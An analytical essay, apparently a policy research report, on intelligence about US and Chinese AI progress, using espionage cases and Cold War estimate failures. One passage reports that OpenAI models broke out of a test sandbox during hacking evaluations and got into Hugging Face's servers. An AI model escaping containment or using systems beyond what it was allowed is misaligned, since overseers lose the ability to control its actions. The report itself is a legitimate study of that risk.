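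It is much harder to believe that the White House in the scenario could name China with certainty by the same morning. Anthropic traced distillation to particular companies by combining account records, infrastructure, other firms' observations and, for MiniMax, the company's published plans. The NSA, CISA and FBI said only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the copying, even though, by their account, it had gone on for nearly two years. The White House could reach a firm view faster if American intelligence had a source in the operation, but the evidence in the scenario comes from the victim's own monitoring.

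Dean's supplement allows a month for detection, which is more reasonable, though a theft that went unnoticed for a month could easily go unnoticed for much longer. DeepCent never publishes Agent-2, so nobody outside the company could test where the model came from. If the alarm had failed, the US government would have needed an intercept or a human source to learn of the theft, and Dean estimates that it had very few sources inside DeepCent.

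## What China can learn about American laboratories

In *AI 2027*, Beijing has the most exact knowledge of its rival because it has spies inside OpenBrain. Real American companies may have spies on their staff too, but they also publish a great deal that anyone in China can read for free. Any estimate of what Beijing gains from espionage has to exclude what the companies have already announced.

### What the companies publish and what they keep back

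American companies usually publish a system card with each frontier model, reporting how it did on tests of ability and safety. They sometimes also reveal what happened before the release. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed when its staff began using Mythos Preview, so a Chinese analyst can adjust the lag measured from public releases to account for Anthropic's delay. American analysts have to guess how long DeepSeek waited before releasing its models.

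American companies also announce their datacentres, and listed ones report their spending in securities filings. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, an essay for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club, cites the $500 billion planned for the Stargate datacentres. Zhou also writes that OpenAI had planned to install 8,000 to 31,000 chips in north-east England, but paused the project in April 2026 because electricity was expensive and a grid connection would take three to eight years. Epoch AI, by contrast, had to look for smears over cooling fans to work out which buildings at Horinger were running.

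Public reports even cover how fast the companies' research is speeding up. METR, for example, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Without that report, a foreign agency would have needed a very well-placed source to learn this.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had broken out of a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. The company had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards lowered. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and got into its servers. Later that month, *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026) retold OpenAI's account on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, where readers could learn that the stronger model existed and something of what it could do.

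The companies withhold their best models' weights, their training methods and most details of models still in development. Anthropic had most of METR's best evidence redacted to keep such information secret. A rival can learn from a system card that an ability is achievable, which is valuable, but still has to work out how to train a model that has it.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives some idea of how useful such methods are. The Harris brothers run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security. Researchers told them that some single insights could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. Private information also leaks through gossip. As early as 2020, when the brothers were independent researchers, they were hearing about companies' confidential training runs from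 friends in the field. Somebody in China with similar friends could have learned as much without recruiting an agent.

### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft of an American AI developer's secrets for use in China was committed by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives the prosecution's account. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal account on Google's cloud service. During those months he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then began founding his own company. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's designs. He moved the files onto his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

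The files described the hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large models, including the design of its own AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Justice Department does not mention model weights among them. A reader would have learned a lot about how Google trains models, but probably little about how good its next model was or when it would be ready.

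In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

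Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application for a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, which said he planned to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. Judge Chhabria found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues worked for the government or that Ding meant to give officials any secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling as saying that Ding had, at most, developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

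The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing.

It isn't clear that anyone else in China saw the files. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defence lawyer would be expected to say this, but the theft convictions did not depend on Ding having passed anything on.

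In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a firm that invests in Chinese start-ups. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the government accused them of taking part in or supporting the theft. The government may have had intelligence that it did not use in court. But sanctions require less proof than a criminal conviction, so they add only a little to the evidence.

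Ding's case is probably a poor guide to what a professional service can do, because courts mostly see thieves who get caught, and Ding stored his employer's secrets on its own cloud. He still copied files for about eleven months and could still download them in December 2023. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but the company evidently didn't stop it quickly. A more careful person, working for an intelligence officer who wanted a few ideas rather than thousands of pages, would have been much harder to catch.

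### The claim that every laboratory is penetrated

Harris and Harris think there are many such people. They wrote in April 2025 that all of America's frontier laboratories "are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party. They based this on a year of work and more than 100 interviews, many with unnamed people, including former intelligence officials and laboratory employees.

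Much of their evidence concerns how easy spying would be. A former OpenAI researcher described one flaw that gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model and another that would have let any employee remove weights undetected. The researcher said the company left both unrepaired for months. Intelligence professionals described how Chinese authorities pressure people with relatives in China, starting with limits on the family's healthcare or careers and escalating to imprisonment. Many researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals, so Beijing could threaten many people, but this is not evidence that any particular one of them has spied.

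Few of the interviews describe actual losses. A former senior intelligence official told the brothers that unpublished Google research had reached China, where university students could read it. In an earlier inquiry, insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. Neither account includes a date or a thief's name. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the earlier inquiry, which Gladstone conducted in coordination with the State Department, found minimal security and people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision.

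The brothers infer that if news of OpenAI's flaws reached them, it had probably reached China as well. They conclude that one should assume Beijing knows every algorithmic secret at every American laboratory and has passed them to leading Chinese companies. In a footnote they acknowledge having "no specific information regarding which companies these would be". The assumption is sensible for an engineer designing a secure building, who has to plan for the worst, but it is much weaker as an estimate of what Beijing knows.

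A laboratory would also count as "penetrated" if one frightened junior engineer reported to a Chinese official, though that engineer might never see the most important results. So the claim that every laboratory has at least one source is much easier to believe than the claim that China has all their secrets. Other informed people have been less sure of even the first claim. Respondents to Dean's poll thought there was about an even chance that a project's top researchers would include at least one spy, although they were judging a government project, which would presumably vet its staff.

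The behaviour of Chinese companies suggests that they don't have the weights of American models. They used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from those models and train their own on them, but a company with stolen weights could have generated the same answers on its own chips. The state might have stolen weights without sharing them with commercial laboratories, although Harris and Harris suppose that Beijing shares at least the algorithms it steals. Harris and Harris also credit DeepSeek with three published techniques that together made its training more than ten times as efficient, so Chinese engineers can evidently find large improvements themselves.

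The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese developers have avoided falling irrecoverably behind only through theft and sabotage supported by the Party's security apparatus. The institute counts distillation as part of this campaign, while American agencies describe Beijing's role more cautiously.

### How Chinese writers judge American progress

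OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was the first big test of how well people in China were following American AI. No Chinese official appears to have said whether the country's agencies expected it, whereas Amy Zegart has said that DeepSeek surprised the CIA. At least one investor, High-Flyer, had been paying attention. It owned about 10,000 A100 chips by May 2023 and had presumably bought them before ChatGPT appeared, since American rules barred their sale to China from October 2022. China as a whole was well behind, by two or three years according to Zhang Yaqin's later estimate.

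Official Chinese publications have been fairly frank about where China trails. Yang Jianlei (2026), in a June article for the Party journal Red Flag Manuscripts, conceded that China was used to "follow-on innovation" and that the West had led most of the core breakthroughs, from deep learning to large models. Yang also listed dependence on foreign training chips among China's weaknesses. A government that allows this in print probably also acknowledges American strengths internally.

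In an essay published on 23 September, Zhou wrote that the gap was still narrowing. Like most American estimates, the essay relied on public rankings and the companies' releases. It cited Kimi K3's rank of fourth among 189 models on Artificial Analysis's index, and the fact that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding security flaws. These are flattering choices, since K3 did much worse than American models on the British and American governments' hacking tests. The ranking was also out of date, because K3 had fallen to ninth by the middle of September.

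Officials can know the scores and still disagree about how much they matter. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, describes America's pursuit of the "singularity", the moment when machines surpass people, as almost religious. Di prefers China's concentration on practical applications and compares the AI boom to the dot-com bubble. Yang likewise regards AI as a tool of production and criticises the West for piling up computing power. Officials who think this way might not be alarmed even by an accurate report that American laboratories were automating their research. Washington may have made a similar mistake by not taking DeepSeek's public papers seriously.

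Some people in China do take the possibility seriously. In November 2026 Qing Yuan published the essay *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* in Qiushi, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing wrote that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website repeated the warning eleven days later.

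jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, collected reactions to the essay. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down. The Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", without the technical sense of AI rapidly improving itself.

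Qing names no American model in the warning and does not estimate how close any laboratory is to such an explosion. Everything in it could have come from public sources, including the incident that Zhong described in July. The essay is good evidence that the idea has reached the Party's main theory journal, but little can be inferred from it about what Chinese intelligence knows.

### From having a secret to using it

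For stolen information to affect a decision in Beijing, somebody has to obtain it, somebody has to understand it, and a leader has to hear about it. The public evidence for each step varies a good deal:

| Information | Obtained | Understood | Reached leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's supercomputer files | By Ding, with no sign that he passed them on | Probably by Ding, who was an engineer | No sign |
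| Unpublished Google research | Yes, according to one unnamed former official | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's unreleased model in July | Yes, from OpenAI's own account | Yes, at least in outline | Probably, since a Party website covered it |
| AI speeding up AI research | Yes, from public reports | Yes, at leading Chinese companies | The idea reached Qiushi |

Understanding stolen information is often harder than stealing it. Plans for Google's chips would be of limited use to a company without a factory that could make them, and a hint about a training method helps most when the recipient already has a strong team. China now has such teams. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Researchers at these companies could explain a stolen American result to an official,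 though their employers would have commercial reasons to make it sound more or less impressive.

Outsiders don't know whether Xi Jinping receives an estimate of how far ahead OpenAI or Anthropic is, or how good that estimate would be. AI has certainly come to his attention. He called for greater awareness of its risks at a conference in Shanghai in July. President Trump met him on 19 November and said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

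### Which side sees more

America can study China's best released models more closely than China can study America's, because Chinese companies publish the weights and often the methods. Chinese testers can only query American models over the internet, often through accounts they are not supposed to have. American engineers can read how DeepSeek trained V3, but Chinese engineers who want OpenAI's methods have to rediscover them, hear about them or steal them.

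China probably knows more about unreleased American models than the United States knows about unreleased Chinese ones, and unreleased models matter most in the takeover scenarios. American companies disclose incidents, internal dates and outside assessments of their research, while Chinese companies disclose little of this kind. American staff also talk to outsiders, and their companies' security has been poor. Harris and Harris suggest that Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's advances than Washington does, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies. That is possible, but depends on how much the companies choose to tell their own government. OpenAI, for example, briefed senior officials on its first reasoning model before releasing it.

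Most of what people in China can be shown to know about American AI comes from open sources. Zhou's figures, Zhong's account of the July incident and the warning in Qiushi did not require espionage. Spies could add most where the companies publish least, on training methods and the abilities of models still in development, but the public evidence of spying there is largely anonymous testimony and the case of one clumsy engineer. American companies could make Beijing depend more on spies by publishing less, but customers, investors, outside safety researchers and the US government rely on many of the same documents.

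## How accurate past estimates of secret weapons programmes were

American agencies keep most of their current assessments of Chinese AI secret, but the government has declassified many of their older estimates of foreign weapons. Historians can compare those estimates with what satellites, defectors, inspectors and invading armies later revealed. Correct estimates rarely lead to inquiries, so the best-known cases are mostly failures. These cases are more useful for learning how agencies make mistakes than for judging how often they make them.

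### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had first forecast the date in October 1946, expecting a bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) finds that further analysis made the forecasts more precise but less accurate. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Truman the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable.

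Officials grew more confident in their estimates as the Soviet test approached. The State Department (1949) circulated an estimate dated 1 July 1949, eight weeks before the test, with a note that "positive reliable intelligence" supported what had been educated guesses for the first time. The estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, which was almost four years too late, and its earliest date was about ten months too late. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee did better with January 1951, which was 16 months too late.

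Analysts in both countries thought that a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviet Union back. America had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1–2%. Western governments also restricted exports of ore-processing equipment. The CIA took its figures for Soviet reserves from pre-war geological surveys and did not know that by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals.

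The CIA did have evidence that its figures were wrong. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was to extract uranium metal from ore, and the quantity implied as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. At that rate, the roughly 2,700 tons that analysts thought the Soviet Union had, including reserves, would have run out in less than four years. The analysts gave more weight to their estimate of the reserves than to the calcium report, and concluded that the reserves could not support such a large project.

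Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly scientists, may have been unused to the softer information from secret sources. The office was also busy with other subjects. None of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to Soviet atomic energy.

The government learned of the test after an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive debris on its filters on 3 September (Burr, 2009). The monitoring network had begun routine operation only that spring, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused all 111 of its earlier alerts. On 9 September Hillenkoetter told Truman that the first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia (Burr, 2019). Eleven days later, CIA analysts who had lost touch with the scientific work issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

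Hillenkoetter told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which was roughly true of the earliest date but not of the most probable one. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) made the same flattering comparison later in October.

### What Soviet spies gained

Soviet intelligence knew much more about the American bomb than the CIA knew about the Soviet one, because it had sources inside the Manhattan Project. One was the physicist Klaus Fuchs, whom the British arrested a few months after the Soviet test. The Lyncean Group (2016) notes that, because of espionage, the first Soviet bomb may have been very similar to the one America dropped on Nagasaki. Burr writes that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

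If that is right, a Soviet Union without spies would have tested its bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, close to the British forecast. Espionage would then explain up to about half of the CIA's error, and the misjudged uranium supply probably explains much of the rest. The CIA made no allowance for stolen secrets, and Steury reports that as late as July 1950 it believed the Soviet Union had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project.

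### Bombers and missiles

American agencies overestimated Soviet bomber production in the 1950s. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that the factory had built about twice as many, and the official 1956 estimate allowed for 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then looked at tail numbers in photographs and found some ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, so production was about half the official figure. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

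By then the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first satellite, Sputnik. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts dropped the bombers from their forecast but kept the number 500 and applied it to missiles. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) confirms that analysts estimated in December 1957 that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Analysts later became more cautious, and in February 1960 they forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961.

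The real number was probably four, not counting any at the test range. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), an estimate that the State Department later published, found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first ICBM at only four launchers, all at one complex. The February 1960 forecast was therefore 35 to 50 times too high.

The agencies also disagreed widely with each other. Their forecasts of the Soviet ICBM force in mid-1963 changed as follows:

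| Date of forecast | Main estimate | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 400 | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | Agreed with the main estimate | 250 |

In October 1963 analysts put the operational force at 105 to 120 launchers, plus about 15 at the test range. The last main forecast was therefore very accurate, but it was only two years old, and the June 1961 forecast had been as much as double the correct figure, or more. The Air Force's estimates were the least accurate each time. A large Soviet force helped its case for funding its own missiles, but its analysts also expected the Soviet Union to deploy the missile in large numbers because it had tested well.

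In a draft briefing note of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates, wrote that analysts were on "reasonably firm ground" when they described what the Soviet missile could do, because American radar and other sensors could follow its tests. He called their evidence on how many the Soviet Union had deployed "fragmentary and equivocal". Kent would have preferred to give no number, but military planners needed one. That summer, the agencies' figures for the existing force still ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a memorandum published by the State Department (1961).

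Satellites did most to settle the matter. The first successful Corona mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was working for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing about his missiles. Analysts did not accept this on his word alone. Bird and Bird explain that, to show the missiles did not exist, analysts needed photographs of everywhere the Soviet Union might have put them.

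By September 1961 analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to hold Soviet missile sites. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), published by the State Department, they cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Many suspected sites had turned out to be empty, and two of the five confirmed or possible complexes were in places nobody had suspected.

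The photographs were less useful for working out what Soviet leaders wanted. The Soviet Union had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few of its clumsy first model of ICBM and wait for a better one, whereas analysts had assumed it would build ICBMs quickly to threaten American bomber bases. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was building a very large force of shorter-range missiles aimed mainly at Europe. By 1963 American analysts had identified about 675 launch positions for these missiles, but admitted they still had difficulty understanding why Soviet leaders wanted so many.

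### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. Western governments became suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The West did not learn how large the programme was until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its leading institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris.

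In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) reports Pasechnik's revelation that an organisation called Biopreparat had been developing new pathogens, some of them genetically engineered, under the cover of civilian research since the mid-1970s. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 institutes and production plants under civilian cover, as well as five military sites, and dates the full disclosure to a further defection in 1992. The size of the error is unclear without a Western figure from before 1989 to compare with these, but the West had plainly underestimated the programme by a large margin for more than a decade.

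Satellites were of limited use here because a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes anthrax. Even an American agent who had read Mikhail Gorbachev's papers could have passed on falsehoods in good faith. Hoffman found a 1990 letter in which Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry, gave Gorbachev a very selective account of the programme.

### Iraq

American agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme and overestimated it twelve years later. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb until the late 1990s, because they had found no formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they learned from defectors and other sources that Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry, reports that this discovery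 influenced their judgments for years.

By October 2002 most American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it. They also believed it had biological weapons and probably up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. After the invasion, American investigators found no nuclear programme after 1991 and no substantial stocks of biological or chemical weapons. The agencies were right that Iraq's missiles exceeded the permitted range, but the WMD Commission called them "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

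Most agencies wrongly thought that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts treated the rockets as a cover story. Because Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme before, they took the lack of evidence for a current one as a sign that Iraq was hiding it well.

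The agencies' claims about biological weapons relied heavily on one source, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account of mobile laboratories. Defenders of the agencies argue that Saddam Hussein's past behaviour made the mistake natural, and that other countries' services made it too. The commission accepted that suspicion was reasonable, but faulted analysts for hiding how little evidence they had. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* goes further, arguing that the extent of the nuclear and chemical threat was "largely knowable at the time", though the biological threat was much less certain.

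### What agencies tended to get wrong

Underestimates and overestimates are about equally common in these cases, and some lasted much longer than others:

| Programme | Error | How long it lasted | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Almost four years too late | About three years | Radioactive debris |
| Soviet bombers | Output about twice too high | About two years | Tail numbers |
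| Soviet ICBMs | Up to 50 times too high, for the 1960 forecast | Almost four years | Satellites, helped by a spy |
| Soviet biological weapons | Far too low | More than a decade | A defector |
| Iraq, 1990 | Several years too late | Months | War and defectors |
| Iraq, 2002 | Found programmes that did not exist | Until after the invasion | Searches on the ground |

Agencies did best with large objects that stayed in one place. According to the CIA's history, the United States could keep an accurate, current count of Soviet ICBM launchers after 1961. Laboratory work and leaders' plans were much harder to judge. Photographs could not show that Soviet leaders had chosen to skip a generation of missiles, or that Iraq had given up its weapons. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of Iraq's decisions.

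When analysts lacked evidence, they relied on assumptions about what the rival must want or on what had happened in America. The CIA based its timetable for the Soviet bomb on the Manhattan Project, although Soviet scientists had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. An analyst could make the same mistake by assuming that a Chinese laboratory needs as long as OpenAI did to develop a new kind of model.

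Iraq also shows how one surprise can distort the next estimate. As of mid-2026, American analysts do not seem to have overcorrected after DeepSeek's R1 by crediting China with secret models on thin evidence, though they easily could have. Axios reported that the agencies were still underestimating how fast China was catching up.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI is easier to follow than the Soviet bomb was in one important way, because Chinese AI companies publish papers and often the models themselves, which Americans can then test. The CIA's physicists had hoped to track Soviet work through published papers, but by March 1948, according to CIA field reports, no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. They also had no way to get a Soviet warhead to test.

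Kent could describe a Soviet missile from its tests but could not count how many were deployed. Unreleased AI models pose nearly the opposite problem, because an agency cannot see their tests.

Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, and the Soviet case shows the risk of relying too heavily on their supply to estimate progress. Analysts in the 1940s knew that the Soviet Union lacked good ore and faced export controls, so they thought they knew how fast it could build a bomb. But they had missed a domestic source of uranium, and the Soviet Union used poorer material than they thought practical. Smuggled chips and more efficient training methods could mislead analysts of Chinese AI in the same way, although datacentres are easier to photograph than underground ore.

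A company can also finish training a powerful model without releasing anything that a distant sensor could detect, whereas a nuclear test releases debris. Debris from the August 1949 test showed American scientists within a few weeks that the Soviet Union had set off a plutonium bomb, and roughly when. This corrected a bad estimate even though the CIA had no source near the test. If a company kept its model private, a wrong estimate might last for years, as it did with Biopreparat.

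A missile force also takes time to build. All 18 ICBM complexes that analysts had identified by October 1963 dated from before December 1961, and many of their launchers were still under construction. By contrast, a developer can copy a finished AI model to other datacentres in hours or days. The developer still needs chips to run the copies, so an agency that had counted the chips could estimate how many copies could run at once. But the agency would have little time to notice that the rival was going from one experimental model to thousands of working copies.

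Some people who take the scenarios seriously rely on the parts of the nuclear record that support their view. Dean's comparison with spies on the Manhattan Project supports *AI 2027*'s account of what Beijing knows, since Soviet spies did obtain detailed technical secrets from that closely guarded project. The success of satellites after 1961 is also a good reason to believe Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that large datacentres are hard to hide.

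Critics point to differences that matter more for unreleased models. The history supports Arnold's objection about missed algorithms, because agencies repeatedly misjudged work inside laboratories even when they knew the country had the people and equipment to do it. The Manhattan Project also weakens the scenario's claim that Americans would notice a theft within a morning, because almost a year after the Soviet bomb test, the CIA was still denying that the Soviet Union had benefited from spying on the project.

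The reviewer in Inference Magazine expected great powers to want to verify each other's AI capabilities, and states have sometimes been able to do this with weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment, UN inspections helped destroy Iraq's ability to produce chemical weapons on a large scale. But access doesn't always settle a dispute. When British and American experts finally visited Soviet biological sites in January 1991, the Soviets were still hiding their weapons programme, and the experts left more suspicious than before.

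## Giving leaders a warning that is early and exact enough

A president deciding whether to pause an American AI project would want a number, just as the military planners wanted a missile count from Sherman Kent. The president would also want it early enough to use.

### How a finding reaches the president

The United States has 18 intelligence agencies. The White House tells them which subjects matter most, and they assign agents, satellites and intercepts accordingly. Analysts combine the results with public sources and write a judgment. On major subjects, the National Intelligence Council, which works for the Director of National Intelligence, turns the agencies' views into one estimate and notes where they disagree. Briefers then take it to the president and senior advisers.

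Analysts express doubt in two ways. They use standard phrases for probability, so "likely" means a chance of 55% to 80% and "almost certainly" means 95% to 99%. They also state their confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. An analyst could judge it likely that a rival is two months behind but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one source.

AI is difficult for this process from the start because it competes for attention with threats that are killing people now. The U.S. Intelligence Community's public threat assessment (2026) begins with border security, drugs, migration and terrorism, and gives AI about a page. The order of topics in a public document is only a rough guide to the agencies' secret priorities.

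Much of the best evidence about AI isn't secret, which creates a different problem for collection. In 2024, for example, anyone could follow DeepSeek mostly by reading public sources. Merchant (2023), in *Congress to the intel community*, reported that officers on classified networks often can't easily reach the open internet. The article covered a review in which Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee examined the agencies' early reporting on Covid and found that officials had got their most useful warnings from public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts. Jim Himes, a Democrat on the committee, thought the CIA needed to change its culture because its people enjoy stealing secrets more than reading social media.

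The agencies also have few analysts who could judge what they read. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that the main failure over DeepSeek was the government's lack of technical capability (Fist, 2025, *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*). He said that judging foreign models takes people who have worked on frontier-scale ones. Many of those people are in their twenties, and almost all are outside government. The median age of federal scientists and engineers is over 45, compared with 25 on the Manhattan Project. Age is a crude measure, but it is hard to see how someone who has never trained a large model could tell whether a rival's claimed result was plausible.

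### Who compares the two countries

To judge how far China lags, the agencies also need to know about American models, and rules that treat a call to an American company as intelligence collection make it harder for them to learn. The Cipher Brief describes some of these constraints as self-imposed, which suggests that the agencies could loosen them without waiting for Congress.

Easier contact would also bring a risk, because companies have an interest in what the government believes about their rivals. Before DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI gave officials a fairly accurate figure for its own lead but expected the runner-up to be American. An agency with no experts of its own would have had trouble challenging that assessment.

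Responsibility for the comparison is also unsettled. Condoleezza Rice and Amy Zegart wrote for Fox News in early 2025 that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were working to narrow the gap in their knowledge, but that the United States remained vulnerable to technical surprise.

### What has changed since DeepSeek

The most detailed proposal for the agencies came from The Cipher Brief's essay on the surprise. It would enlarge the Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology, a small office under the Director of National Intelligence, into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center. The centre would write its own analysis, plan collection and deal with companies. The National Intelligence Council would also produce regular net assessments, which compare the strengths of both sides, and brief Congress and the public on them each year.

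Fist wanted a team that could predict what unreleased models can do, using intelligence reports and information from American developers. The team could also work from a model's weights, research papers, code or "indirect capability signals". He suggested placing it at the standards agency NIST.

Carmen Medina, a retired CIA deputy director of intelligence, had suggested a cheaper experiment to Merchant, in which analysts using only open sources would compete for several years with colleagues who have top-secret clearances. AI would suit such a contest unusually well because companies release new models every few months. In June 2026, for example, both groups could have predicted how good Moonshot's next model would be, and found out in July which was closer.

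The government's response has been modest, at least in public. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies monitor foreign frontier AI projects, a recommendation that researchers at IAPS, a think tank, singled out for comment. Curl's catalogue of the plan's roughly 125 to 150 actions lists collecting intelligence on such projects under the White House science office. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* names the Department of Energy, CAISI and the National Security Council as the bodies that would assess what the projects mean for national security.

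Congress passed more binding measures in December 2025, in the annual defence act. ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* counts 37 sections on AI in the act, which also authorises the intelligence agencies' work. The main AI section for those agencies, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), provides for chief AI officers and requires agencies to share AI systems and track how well the systems perform. This should make the agencies better at using AI, but it doesn't require them to assess how good China's AI is.

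Congress may have said more in the act's classified annex, though a written instruction wouldn't guarantee results. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* criticizes the agencies for still not setting up the working group on lessons from Ukraine that the previous year's act required. The new act also orders some agencies to survey their analysts about objectivity. The surveys could reveal political pressure on estimates of China, if analysts answer honestly.

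When the next year's bill left committee in May 2026, it was no closer to what the reformers wanted. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has eleven sections on AI, but none of their titles mentions measuring rivals' models. The closest is about the proliferation risk from exporting AI technology. The bill has a strategic warning task force for China and Taiwan, but none for AI. It does include a section on analytic standards and a technology fellowship, which might bring in some of the people Fist had in mind. It would also close the agencies' Innovation Unit and a programme to promote foreign languages critical to intelligence work.

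### What the agencies have said in public

The annual threat assessments have given AI more space without becoming more exact. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the 2024 edition described AI as "moving into its industrial age" and raised concerns about propaganda, surveillance and new chemical weapons. The 2025 edition, quoted in Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US*, said China "almost certainly" had a strategy to displace America as the most influential AI power by 2030. China had largely announced this itself in a plan it published in 2017.

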